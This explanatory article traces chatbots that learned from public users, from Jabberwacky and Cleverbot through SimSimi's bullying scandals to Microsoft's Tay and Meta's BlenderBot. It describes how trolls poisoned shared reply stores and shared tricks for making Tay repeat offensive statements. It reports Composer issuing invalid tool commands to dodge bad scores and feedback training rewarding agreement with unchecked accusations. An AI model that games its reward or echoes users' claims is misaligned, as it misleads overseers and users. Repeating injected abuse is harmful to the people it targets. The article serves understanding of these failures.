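# Chatbots that learned from live public conversations, from Tay to BlenderBot

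## What can it mean for a chatbot to learn from its users?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. Early chatbots relied entirely on what their programmers had written. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, looked for keywords in a message and answered with a prepared line. If a user mentioned their mother, for example, it asked to hear more about their family. It did not learn new replies from its conversations. Jabberwacky, which the British programmer Rollo Carpenter began in 1988, got its replies from the people who talked to it. Several companies and laboratories have since released chatbots to the public, hoping that they would get better at conversation by talking with many people. The best known is Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and took down within a day, after it had posted racist and sexist messages.

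People say all these chatbots "learned from users", but the phrase covers very different mechanisms. A bot that remembers a user's name for ten minutes has learned in some sense, and so has one that repeats a user's insult to the next user. It helps to distinguish such cases by where the user's sentence ended up and which users now receive replies that depend on it.

### Where a sentence can end up

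Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model completes this sentence more or less at random. With each passage of text, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely predictions. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good conversations. After release, the weights normally stay the same.

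A released model can still use what a user tells it, because the software sends it the conversation so far along with each new message. If a user says her name is Ana, the bot may use it ten messages later. This doesn't change anyone else's conversation, and the effect ends when Ana opens a new chat. But when a bot talks in public, as Tay did, everyone can see a reply that merely echoes an insult from the previous message, even though the bot has retained nothing.

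A chatbot with a memory keeps notes on a user between conversations. It stores them outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when the user comes back. BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in 2022, made its notes by summarising. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who writes "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", from which the system might store "I have a black cat." A false note affects the bot's replies to one person only, and that person can usually remove it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, so a user who wants the information gone has to delete both. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

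When a chatbot saves what its users type in a shared store, one person's sentence can reach other people. The classic case is the retrieval chatbot, which picks its reply from stored sentences instead of composing one. Cleverbot, Jabberwacky's successor, searches its saved conversations for something close to what the user just typed and answers with what a human once said in response, so a visitor's line can turn up word for word in a stranger's chat. The operator can delete the line, but someone must first find it and every variant spelling.

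Some retrieval chatbots don't let users add to their store of replies. A team at Facebook released LIGHT, a fantasy role-playing game in which people chatted with computer-run characters. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek et al., 2020) explains that the team used only retrieval models so that it could vet every possible reply for offensive language beforehand. Players' conversations could change how the models chose among the replies, but the team controlled what those replies were.

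Shared stores have also returned in a newer form for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe a store of short lessons open to every agent that connects to it, whoever its user is. They tested it on simulated bank customers, with four attempts at each task. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5, whose weights never changed, had a success rate of 39.7% with the store and 24.8% without it. The researchers work for the company that makes the store, and their test included none of the wrong corrections that members of the public sometimes give.

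Finally, the developer can train the model on the sentence, which may then affect replies to everyone who uses that version. The weights do not store the sentence in a list, and OpenAI tells users that its models do not keep copies of their training text. But OpenAI also removes duplicates from that text to reduce the risk of repetition, which suggests that a model can reproduce a sentence that appears in the text often enough.

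Removing a sentence's influence from a trained model is hard. If a Claude user withdraws permission for training, her later chats are left out, but her earlier ones stay in the models Anthropic has already trained and in training runs already under way, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* Training a new model from scratch without the sentence would certainly remove its influence, but Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call that computationally infeasible in most cases. Other methods adjust a finished model and need less computation, but Lizzo and Heck list guarantees of forgetting among their open problems.

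An operator in a hurry has cruder options. It can restore an older version of the weights, but this also discards whatever else the newer version had learned. Or it can leave the model alone and screen its output with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels each message safe or unsafe. If a message is labeled unsafe, the user instead gets a canned response, a prewritten sentence that typically suggests changing the subject.

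Text also moves between these places. When the setting for this is on, OpenAI may train on a personal account's chats and on what ChatGPT has stored about the user. Even if the user has opted out, clicking thumbs up on a reply makes the whole conversation available for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

### Live learning and batch retraining

Live learning means updating a chatbot from user conversations while it is running, so that one user's input can soon affect replies to others. A retrieval chatbot that adds visitors' lines to its store as they arrive is learning live, even if its weights don't change. In batch retraining, the developer collects conversations, filters them, and trains a new version offline, so users' input can affect replies only after that version is released.

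Researchers use the phrase "learn from users" loosely. The title of the BlenderBot 3 report describes the bot as "continually" learning, but in a footnote to that word Shuster and colleagues explain that training happens in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". The LIGHT team also worked in batches. It trained its first models on game dialogues by crowdworkers, who are paid per task to write or judge text. The team then collected 50,982 examples from organic users, meaning members of the public who use a system by choice, retrained on them and released the result. It later collected another 180,010 examples and retrained again.

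Live changes to the weights are rarer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that uses each user message to score the reply before it. A judging model rates the reply +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the score. If the message contains a real correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judging model also condenses it into a hint, which training uses to shift the probabilities of individual words. Scoring and training run alongside the conversations, so nobody waits for an update. The system adapted to its users' preferences in about ten sessions, but those users were simulated to complete tasks, not to make it misbehave.

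Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release new weights for its commercial coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company gathers users' reactions to the current version, turns them into scores, adjusts the weights and runs tests before releasing the new version. This is batch retraining at a speed close to that of live learning. It is unusual. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. A particular sentence from a user can wait much longer than that before a model is trained on it, since Anthropic keeps the chats of users who allow training for five years, under its 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*.

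The delay before batch retraining matters because of data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the data a system learns from to change its later behaviour. A troll, a user who deliberately gives a system bad input or false feedback, can poison a system that learns live, see the result the same afternoon, and find out which tricks work. With batch retraining, the troll has to guess what will work, and the developer has time to remove the harmful examples. If nobody filters the batch, the system will still learn from those examples when it is retrained.

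### Imitation and feedback

One way to train a chatbot on conversations is to have it imitate the users, treating each human message as the correct continuation of what came before it. This suits LIGHT, where the person and the program both play characters and either could have spoken the other's lines. The LIGHT team assumed that an engaged player writes good dialogue even when the model's replies are poor. Imitation makes much less sense for an assistant, because users type requests such as "write me a cover letter", and a bot that copied them would learn to make requests instead of answering them.

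A chatbot can instead learn from users' judgements of its replies, such as a thumbs up or down, a comment, or an accepted or ignored suggestion. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, is one example. Suppose its designers want a suggestion to appear only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They score an accepted suggestion 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion scores on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A model trained to increase its score will therefore withhold its weaker suggestions, even though nobody wrote examples showing it when to make none. Using a more complicated version of this score, Jackson and colleagues trained a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

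Chatbot users rate only a small share of the replies they get, so developers often train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score new replies as good or bad. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained one for BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3, and used its scores to label replies that no user had rated.

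A bot that imitates its users can copy an insult directly. If it learns from feedback instead, the insult is only context for its reply, so a troll has to work harder, coaxing something bad out of the bot and then praising it. Feedback can also teach bad behavior when no one is trying to cause it. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model, Composer, issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because that way it never received a bad score. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures.

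### One false sentence, an hour and a month later

Suppose Tom falsely tells a chatbot that the bakery on Harbour Street puts sawdust in its bread. Priya, who has never met him, asks the same chatbot about Harbour Street an hour later and again a month later.

If the sentence stayed in the text of Tom's conversation, Priya sees no trace of it on either occasion. The same is true if the bot saved it in a memory it keeps for Tom, but Tom may then get a warning about the bakery when he asks next month where to buy lunch.

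A live-learning retrieval chatbot can store Tom's sentence and have it ready for use within the hour. Priya gets it verbatim if her message resembles what the bot said just before Tom typed it. After a month the sentence is still there unless someone has deleted it, but she is probably less likely to get it because the bot has also stored a month of other visitors' lines. Screening new lines with a safety classifier may not help her, because the sentence contains no abusive words and a classifier for toxic language can't check what goes into the bread. The classifier would probably have caught an insult, such as Tom calling the baker a filthy pig.

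When a chatbot learns by changing its weights, Tom's sentence has only some chance of affecting what it tells Priya. A system that updates its weights live may well do so within the hour, but one sentence among thousands changes them very little, so Priya would most likely notice nothing. She might if two hundred of Tom's friends all typed the same thing. Over the following month, later updates could dilute the claim, or strengthen it if people keep repeating it, and the operator has no single line to delete. With batch retraining, Tom's sentence can't affect Priya's answers within the hour, because the model she is using finished training before he typed it. A month later, if a new version has come out and the filter kept Tom's conversation, that version may have a faint tendency to mention sawdust.

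That is what happens if the bot imitates its users. Suppose instead that it learns from feedback. It answered Tom with "How awful, I'd never eat there", and he clicked thumbs up. Training on that click rewards the bot for agreeing with an accusation it could not check. An hour later, Priya would see no difference unless the system updates very fast. A month later, with a new version out, she might hear nothing about sawdust but find the bot slightly more willing to agree with whatever she says about any shop on the street.

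### Chronology

Jabberwacky began in 1988 and went online in 1997. SimSimi appeared in 2002, Cleverbot in October 2008 and XiaoIce in 2014. Tay ran in March 2016, and Zo followed that December. The first BlenderBot and the paper on the LIGHT game came out in 2020. Lee Luda appeared in December 2020 and BlenderBot 2 in 2021. BlenderBot 3 opened to the public on 5 August 2022, and BlenderBot 3x followed in June 2023.

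## How did Jabberwacky, Cleverbot and SimSimi learn from the crowd?

In 1982, six years before he began Jabberwacky, Rollo Carpenter had the idea of a program that talks by reusing its visitors' lines. *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by Existor, the company that runs Cleverbot, explains the idea with an imaginary version that has no saved lines. A visitor types "hello". The program saves this as a way to open a conversation and, having no other line, sends "hello" back. The visitor types "how are you?", and the program saves that as something to say after "hello". It now has two lines to choose from, and further messages add more.

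Nobody had to write replies in advance. Jabberwacky's website, quoted in *Jabberwacky* (Rettberg, 2004), describes the bot as having no hard-coded rules and says it "uses only learnt material". The method also doesn't depend on any particular language. Cleverbot could not fully handle Greek script until late 2014, but a year later it had nearly 40,000 rows of Greek, almost all of them from visitors.

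### From stored line to reply

Cleverbot stores its own lines paired with the replies people typed, and records which conversation each pair came from. It chooses a stored reply to reuse by comparing whole lines, and it considers earlier lines in the conversation as well as the latest. Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* quotes Carpenter's example: tens of thousands of people may have answered "how are you?", and the rest of the conversation helps the program choose among their answers.

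Existor's article leaves out the formula for similarity, so the scores in this example are made up. Suppose the store holds three exchanges. The program gives each one up to 1 point for how closely its last line matches the visitor's message, and up to 1 more for how closely the earlier conversation matches. A visitor called Leo chats about fishing and asks the bot's name. Later he mentions his homework and asks its name again. Finally he asks whether it is a robot.

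| Earlier topic | Bot's line | Person's answer | Score for "What's your name?" | Score for "What's your name again?" | Score for "Are you a robot?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | What's your name? | Maya | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.9 + 0.7 = **1.6** | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Fishing | What is your name? | Frank | 0.9 + 0.8 = **1.7** | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Computers | Are you a robot? | No, I'm human. You're the robot. | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 1.0 + 0.3 = **1.3** |

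The bot tells Leo that its name is Frank, then Maya, and then says that it is human and he is the robot. Each answer was presumably true of the person who first typed it. The program tries to match the conversation so far, including "Frank", but nothing in the method requires its next answer to agree with the earlier one. If Leo types "You said Frank, you liar", the program saves that too and may send it to a later visitor.

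Antonella De Angeli, a researcher at the University of Manchester, studied Jabberwacky's logs with Carpenter. In *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, they explain that the bot often claimed to be human because most of the people who had talked to it had done so, and that it called users robots for much the same reason. The word "liar" came up 22 times in their sample, usually after the bot had contradicted itself.

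Most of the matches Cleverbot finds in a long conversation are partial, because its store of saved conversations is far too small to cover everything people might say. If people had only 1,000 plausible things to say at each turn, there would be a billion possible conversations of three lines, and in 2015 Cleverbot was choosing its replies from 279 million rows. Its side of a long conversation is therefore made up of lines by many different strangers. Existor argues that with an infinitely large store and infinitely fast lookup, the program could respond exactly as a human would, because it could always find a saved conversation identical to the present one, including the name it gave ten lines ago.

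Existor also trained a small language model on 7.5 million rows of the same data. The model was an RNN, a type of neural network, but when a user told it so, it answered "no i'm not". So the denials seem to come from the data, whether a program retrieves the lines or imitates them.

### Tests against human judges

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge holds typed conversations with a computer and a person. The computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest based on this test. It went to the program the judges considered the best simulation, even if nobody mistook it for a person (Mind Hacks, *Beware the Jabberwack, my son*, 2005). Jabberwacky shared third place in 2003 and came second in 2004, then won in 2005 as a character called George and in 2006 as one called Joan.

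The transcripts in MIT Technology Review's *How To Be Human* (2006) show how far a winner could be from passing. Joan gave its age as 26 and, a few lines later, as 9,432, then told the judge it was human. John Barnden, an AI researcher on the panel, found Joan more coherent than its rivals but very obviously a program. Kevin Warwick, another judge, was disappointed at how little the entrants had improved since he last judged the contest in 2001. Carpenter complained that the contest didn't help entrants understand why they had failed.

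He thought his program mainly needed more data. It had several million lines at the time, and he estimated it would need at least ten times as many to pass as intelligent. By 2015 Cleverbot was using dozens of times as many, but Existor conceded that it forgot names and preferences and could suddenly change the subject.

Cleverbot's best-known result comes from the Techniche festival in Guwahati, India, on 3 September 2011. According to the news site IOL, 30 volunteers each chatted by text with an unknown partner for four minutes, half of them with Cleverbot and half with a person. An audience followed the conversations on large screens and cast 1,334 votes. Cleverbot scored 59.3% and the human 63.3%.

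Live Science reported that Cleverbot had "fooled" 59% of the people it talked to, and that some analysts considered this a pass because it was better than chance. But the votes came from the audience, and it is unclear what they measured. IOL took the figure to be the share of voters who thought Cleverbot was human, whereas Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test* describes ratings of how human each conversation seemed, on a scale from 0 to 10. If Guinness is right, 59.3% is an average rating, and 50% does not represent chance. The score could then have been the same if everyone in the audience found Cleverbot fairly lifelike but nobody took it for a person.

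The human's score is a better benchmark than 50%, and Cleverbot came within four points of it. That is impressive for a program with no model of what its words mean. But the votes concerned only 15 or 30 conversations with Cleverbot, depending on which account is correct, so a few lucky ones could have raised its score considerably. The festival version was also stronger than the public one, searching its database 42 times before each reply instead of three. Existor also mentions, without giving details, a result in which Cleverbot scored 42%.

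### Keeping abuse out of the store

Jabberwacky reused its visitors' lines, so its politeness depended on which lines it kept. De Angeli and Carpenter sampled 146 conversations from its log for 22 November 2004, including every one with more than 20 messages from the user. Ten were mainly in languages other than English. Of the remaining 136, 14 were mainly about hard-core sex, and the users in these were mostly abusive. Insults and obscenities made up about a tenth of the common nouns, verbs and adjectives that users typed. Jabberwacky's replies were generally polite because filters had removed most of this material.

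Cleverbot uses filters too. Its operator, Existor, keeps a full record of what people type, but the bot draws its replies from a separate active set of rows. The rules for the active set favour longer lines without repetition, and largely exclude swearing and explicit references to sex. They seem to be strict, since most new rows apparently stayed out of use. The active set grew from 279 million rows in October 2015 to 320 million on 2 December, while Existor was collecting 4 to 7 million interactions a day, or well over 100 million in total.

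Much of this filtering checks lines against lists that people compile by hand, and Existor's lists are more complete in English than in most other languages. The bot can pick up Greek from its visitors without any programming, but someone who knows Greek still has to list the Greek obscenities. SimSimi's operator had this problem with Thai.

### SimSimi's taught answers

Visitors to Jabberwacky's website could correct the bot when it gave an odd reply, according to Mind Hacks. SimSimi, which the South Korean company ISMaker created in 2002, also relies on users to teach it deliberately, by entering a prompt and the answer it should give. Fierce Network's *Thai chatbot opens defamation debate* reports that SimSimi requests a suitable answer when someone types a sentence it doesn't recognise. All users share the taught answers. According to SimSimi's App Store page, tens of millions of people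 have taught it by hand, and anyone can teach the official version, "Everyone's SimSimi".

Attacking a particular person is much easier in SimSimi than in Cleverbot. In SimSimi, a bully can enter a classmate's name as the prompt and an insult as the answer. In Cleverbot, he would have to get the bot to mention her, type the insult in reply, and hope that a later conversation matched his.

SimSimi's many users offer little protection to someone whose bully teaches it a nasty answer to her name. If thousands of people have taught SimSimi answers to "hello", a single nasty one should rarely come up. But the bully may be the only person who has taught it an answer to her name, in which case everyone who types the name is likely to see what he wrote.

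### Thailand, Ireland and Brazil

SimSimi first learned Thai from its early users in Thailand, many of whom taught it politics and profanity. Its operator screened Korean replies for swear words, but not yet Thai ones. By February 2012, it was making offensive remarks when users mentioned certain names, particularly those of politicians, The Nation reported. In The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*, the culture minister, Sukumol Kunplome, said her government was seeking the developer's help in removing rude replies. The developer agreed to take a list of Thai curse words and erase them, according to PRI (2012).

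Thailand's minister for information technology also warned that people who posted libellous SimSimi replies online could face prosecution, even if the program had generated them (Saiyasombut, 2012, *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms*). The developer eventually withdrew Thai, and SimSimi answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response". Questions in English about the prime minister or her brother still produced insults. Fierce Network describes the withdrawal as the developer's own decision under pressure, though some reports call it a ban.

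Fierce Network defended SimSimi by saying it merely reflected what Thailand's smartphone users thought, but a shared store of replies can't show that. If SimSimi insults a politician, at least one person taught it the insult, but the reply alone doesn't show how many others agree.

In Ireland, the targets were schoolchildren. The Irish Times reported in *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users* that SimSimi had become the country's most downloaded app by March 2017, and that people were typing in names to see what others had written about them. A parent quoted in The Journal's *What is SimSimi and how has it been used* (2017) said she had found "vile, disgusting comments" about her daughter. Schools sent warnings to parents. On 29 March the operator suspended access, and Irish users saw the message "I do not talk in Ireland for a while."

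The operator had known that this could happen. The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017) quotes the app's description in the Windows store, which blamed "abusers" for SimSimi's nasty words and stressed that users taught it everything. The app had a filter for "bad words", but some reviewers quoted in IBTimes's *What is SimSimi?* complained that SimSimi had told them to kill themselves. A reply can do that without containing any word such a filter would catch.

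A year later, in April 2018, the operator also suspended the app in Brazil, where it was popular with children, after accusations of sexual messages, bullying and death threats. Wikipedia's *SimSimi* quotes the developer's admission that the app had had "a significant negative social impact in Brazil" and that the suspension was inevitable.

SimSimi's operator now restricts the app by age. It says on the App Store page that it invests heavily in safety but can't guarantee the app is perfectly safe. Some reviewers there complain in Portuguese that the app has become boring and that they preferred it with the swearing.

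### Bot or Not?

In 2014 the programmer Anthony Garvan released *Bot or Not?*, an online game that paired each player with either another player or a bot and asked them to guess which. The bot learned from its conversations with players. The game went viral on Reddit. When Garvan tried it himself some time later, he typed "Hi!" and the bot replied with a racial slur.

Garvan told the story in 2016, after Microsoft's Tay had similar trouble, and a Washington Post article that NDTV republished gives the details. He read comments about the game and found that some players had realized the bot would eventually reuse their phrases. A "handful" of them had then spammed it with racist messages. Cleverbot has millions of interactions a day, so a few such people would make little difference to how it answers a greeting. Garvan's bot presumably had far fewer lines to choose from, so the racist messages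 made up a large enough share to appear in reply to "Hi!"

He removed the slurs and changed the game so that it mildly trolled anyone who tried to put them back. This at least partly solved the problem. He thought that he and Microsoft had both forgotten that data "comes from the deeply flawed world we live in".

### Finding a bad line and recognising one

Garvan could clean up his bot because he could search its stored phrases. If the store also records conversations, as Cleverbot's does, the operator can see what led up to an offensive line and check what else the same visitor typed. Deleting the line doesn't change the other replies. Microsoft's XiaoIce also retrieved some of its replies, and it had the same advantage for those.

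Deciding which lines are bad is much harder. In one conversation from August 2005, Jabberwacky refused to give a user its address, saying "You'd kill me if I told you." The user answered "Yes I would." That line contains no abusive language for a filter to catch, and it would be a fine reply to "Would you like some cake?" But Jabberwacky could also say it to a visitor who asks "Would you hurt me?" Later in the same conversation, the user threatened to kill Jabberwacky and it replied "Good." An earlier visitor had probably typed that in answer to something pleasant.

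A moderator can read a stored line in its original context but can't foresee every conversation in which the program will reuse it. SimSimi's pairs are easier to check because each answer is stored with its prompt. A moderator who sees "yes" as the answer to "should I hurt myself?" knows to delete it, while a filter that looks only at the answer would let it through. But some pairs make sense only to people who know the person they refer to. If the prompt is the name of a girl at a school in Cork and the answer is "ask her about Saturday", a moderator in Seoul can't tell whether it is a friendly joke or part of a campaign against her.

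## What happened to Tay in March 2016, and who was to blame?

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24 with the personality of a 19-year-old girl. The company's research division and Bing team had based it on the technology behind XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that was already popular in China. People could talk to Tay on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe.

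Tay was "designed to be entertainment," Kati London, who led its development, told BuzzFeed News. It told jokes, shared horoscopes, played games such as Two Truths and a Lie, and commented on selfies. Microsoft said it had built Tay from anonymized public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) points out that Microsoft didn't say which public data it used, so outsiders could not check the data for bias.

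Microsoft also promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Many people took this to mean that Tay would pick up its opinions from the people it talked to, but the company's explanations were vaguer. London said Tay would learn to speak to each user in a more appropriate and relevant way, and when BuzzFeed's reporter asked how, she called it "part of the special sauce". According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, Tay kept track of details such as a user's nickname, favourite food and relationship status, and Microsoft said that more chatting would make the experience more personal. A spokesperson also said the company would evolve Tay in response to what it saw in her conversations, which sounds as if staff would read them and make changes.

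The slogan could therefore have meant a memory for each user, revisions by staff, live learning, or some mixture. Only live learning would have let one user's abuse change Tay's replies to everyone else within hours.

### Defences at launch

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, later wrote that the company had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. One visible defence was the canned response Tay gave when someone mentioned Eric Garner, a black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold.

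In *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, Caroline Sinders (2016), a professional chatbot designer and tester, listed subjects for which Microsoft had prepared nothing similar, including rape, domestic violence and Gamergate. Gamergate was an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Spokane Public Radio (2016) reported that developers usually stop their chatbots from repeating words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", but Tay apparently had no such block.

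BuzzFeed's launch-day article supports this. The reporter spent a week with Tay before its release and asked whether it would kill baby Hitler. It answered, "Of course." He liked this, and contrasted Tay with Facebook's assistant, M, which wouldn't take a position on the question. London boasted that Tay "definitely has positions on things". This may help explain why the filters were so limited. A bot that answered every contentious question with "I don't know anything about that" would have been safer, but would have lacked much of what Microsoft was advertising. Testers who wanted Tay to be cheeky might well have counted the Hitler answer as a success.

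### Sixteen hours, and a second appearance

Tay posted its first tweet, "hellooooooo world!!!", on the morning of Wednesday 23 March. Journalists at first found it funny, rude and often confusing. Users then began asking it about race and politics. Within a day it had posted tweets that praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted women and black people. One called the game developer Zoë Quinn, a target of Gamergate, a "whore". Quinn posted a screenshot with the comment "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me."

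Microsoft deleted many of the tweets, though screenshots kept circulating. After about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today", and the company took it offline.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. On Thursday it said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", as quoted in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016). In another statement that day, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as quoted in *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (AFP, 2016). On Friday 25 March, Lee published an apology saying that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as quoted in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Lee still described a coordinated attack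 by "a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. But he also wrote that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" in failing to prepare for it, and he took full responsibility for that. He said Tay would return only when the company was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

Tay came back online by accident five days later. On 30 March it tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Twitter normally showed an account's replies only to followers who also followed the person it was answering. But Tay was also answering itself, so its messages flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, Fortune (2016) reported. Microsoft made the account private and said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes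 Up Again on Twitter*. That same day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was giving the keynote at Build, its developer conference. Microsoft never publicly relaunched Tay.

### Was it an attack?

There is good evidence that people set out to corrupt Tay. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) cites reports that users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots of their conversations with Tay and explained how to make it repeat offensive statements on command. This was loose coordination, since a stranger could use a posted trick without any further planning.

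Microsoft blamed an attack, but some people got offensive replies without trying. On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review told another user she doubted that Tay could summarize a Wikipedia article, since it had already failed to tell her whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's. Tay replied to both of them with a sentence accusing Swift of rape. In *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), the reporter accepted that Microsoft's explanation might be partly true, but wrote that she hadn't done much to provoke the bot. This is only one exchange, and trolls may already have affected Tay's replies by then. Still, Microsoft has to explain why Tay also posted such things to people who weren't attacking it.

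Trolls are even harder to blame for Tay's second appearance, because Microsoft had switched the bot on by mistake and the flood of tweets came from Tay replying to itself.

Even if the whole first episode was an attack and the trolls are to blame for what they typed, Microsoft can still be to blame for building a chatbot that would post it to thousands of people. Lee roughly accepted this in his apology, though he put the attackers first. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, credited Microsoft with owning its mistake but argued that it should have known better because the established state of the art was higher.

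### Could Microsoft have seen it coming?

Quinn thought designers had failed if they weren't asking themselves "how could this be used to hurt someone". In 2015, Coca-Cola had launched a bot that retweeted messages from fans, and the news company Gawker Media had got it to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert interviewed in Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, traced such pranks back nearly two decades. His examples included "Boaty McBoatface", the public's favourite name for a British research ship. Chatbots that took text from their users provided closer precedents. Jabberwacky needed filters in 2004, and a few players had filled *Bot or Not?* with racist messages in 2014.

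Tay's canned response about Eric Garner makes it especially hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Someone at Microsoft had evidently imagined a stranger asking Tay about a racially charged killing and decided not to let it generate its own answer. Anyone planning for that question should soon have thought of questions about the Holocaust.

Lee's claim was narrower, however. He said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed a specific one. That could be true, since no list of dangerous subjects is ever complete. Filters can also fail on subjects that are on the list. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". The answer doesn't mention the Holocaust, so a filter would have had to check the question too, as with SimSimi's taught answers. MIT Technology Review suggested doing this, but it wouldn't have stopped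 Tay from tweeting that the Moon landings were a hoax unless someone had put them on the list.

Microsoft could have predicted that some bad tweets would get past the filters, though not which ones, and planned for the first few hours. Azhar suggested having people moderate Tay for the first few days, even if that slowed its replies. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, an average of 100 a minute. If a moderator needed five seconds per tweet, eight or nine people working at once could have read every one before it went out. Busy periods would have needed longer delays or more moderators, whom Microsoft could have afforded.

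### Shared agency

To study how Twitter users explained Tay, Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about it, each from a different person, posted between 23 March and 6 April. Many users treated Tay as an innocent victim that humanity, Twitter or millennials had corrupted. One person asked why Microsoft should apologize when Tay had just "held up a mirror". Others treated it as a threat and compared it to the machines in the *Terminator* films. Both views tend to draw attention away from the company that designed the bot and chose where to release it.

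Neff and Nagy found neither explanation satisfying and proposed "symbiotic agency", which builds on the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, where people get others to act for them. A troll who wants thousands of people to see a neo-Nazi slogan supplies the words and the intention, and Tay supplies an account with a large following. Neither could have produced that tweet alone. Neff and Nagy count what tools do in such an exchange as agency, so Tay can have some without intending anything. They point out that functionally similar code had behaved well on Chinese social networks, which suggests that the code alone can't explain what happened.

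This describes the troll's use of Tay well. It explains less about the loop of 30 March, in which users played little part, and it doesn't settle who was to blame, even for the first day. Two parties can both contribute to a tweet when only one of them could have prevented it. Each user controlled only their own messages. Microsoft chose the filters, the launch date and Twitter, which was already notorious for harassment, and only Microsoft could switch Tay off. Neff and Nagy say they were not trying to explain why Tay became antisocial.

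### The duties of a developer

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, hold Microsoft mainly responsible. They allow that a learning program's developers, its trainers and even the software share some responsibility, but argue that anyone who releases software that changes itself in response to the public has extra duties. Ordinary software has fixed code at release, and someone can usually trace its errors, but the developer of learning software can't know what it will turn into and should expect it to do things nobody planned. Ignorance of a program's future behaviour is therefore no excuse, and they call releasing it in that state "ethically unacceptable and reckless".

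They reject the defence that Microsoft shut Tay down quickly. They argue that closer human monitoring would have kept the public from seeing any of the offensive tweets, and that the attackers would probably have given up because they couldn't tell whether they had succeeded. This is right only if the monitors read each tweet before it goes out. Staff who only watch the public feed can delete a tweet, but someone may already have taken a screenshot.

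Miller and colleagues also ask whether Microsoft acted because of the tweets or because of the outcry over them. The order of events doesn't settle this. During the day Tay sent several people almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, and some observers suspected that staff had started editing its answers. If they were right, Microsoft knew it had a problem and left Tay running. But the replies might also have come from a canned response that Tay had from the start and Sinders had missed.

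To prevent a repeat, Miller and colleagues want developers to start in a controlled setting with volunteers, test for longer, and be open about what they don't know. They also want something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people. Such a board would probably have objected to Tay. Volunteers might not have helped much, though, since Microsoft had already run user studies and they evidently didn't prevent what happened. People who agree to help test a chatbot are likely to treat it better than 4chan users would, so a controlled trial needs some testers whose job is to make the bot misbehave.

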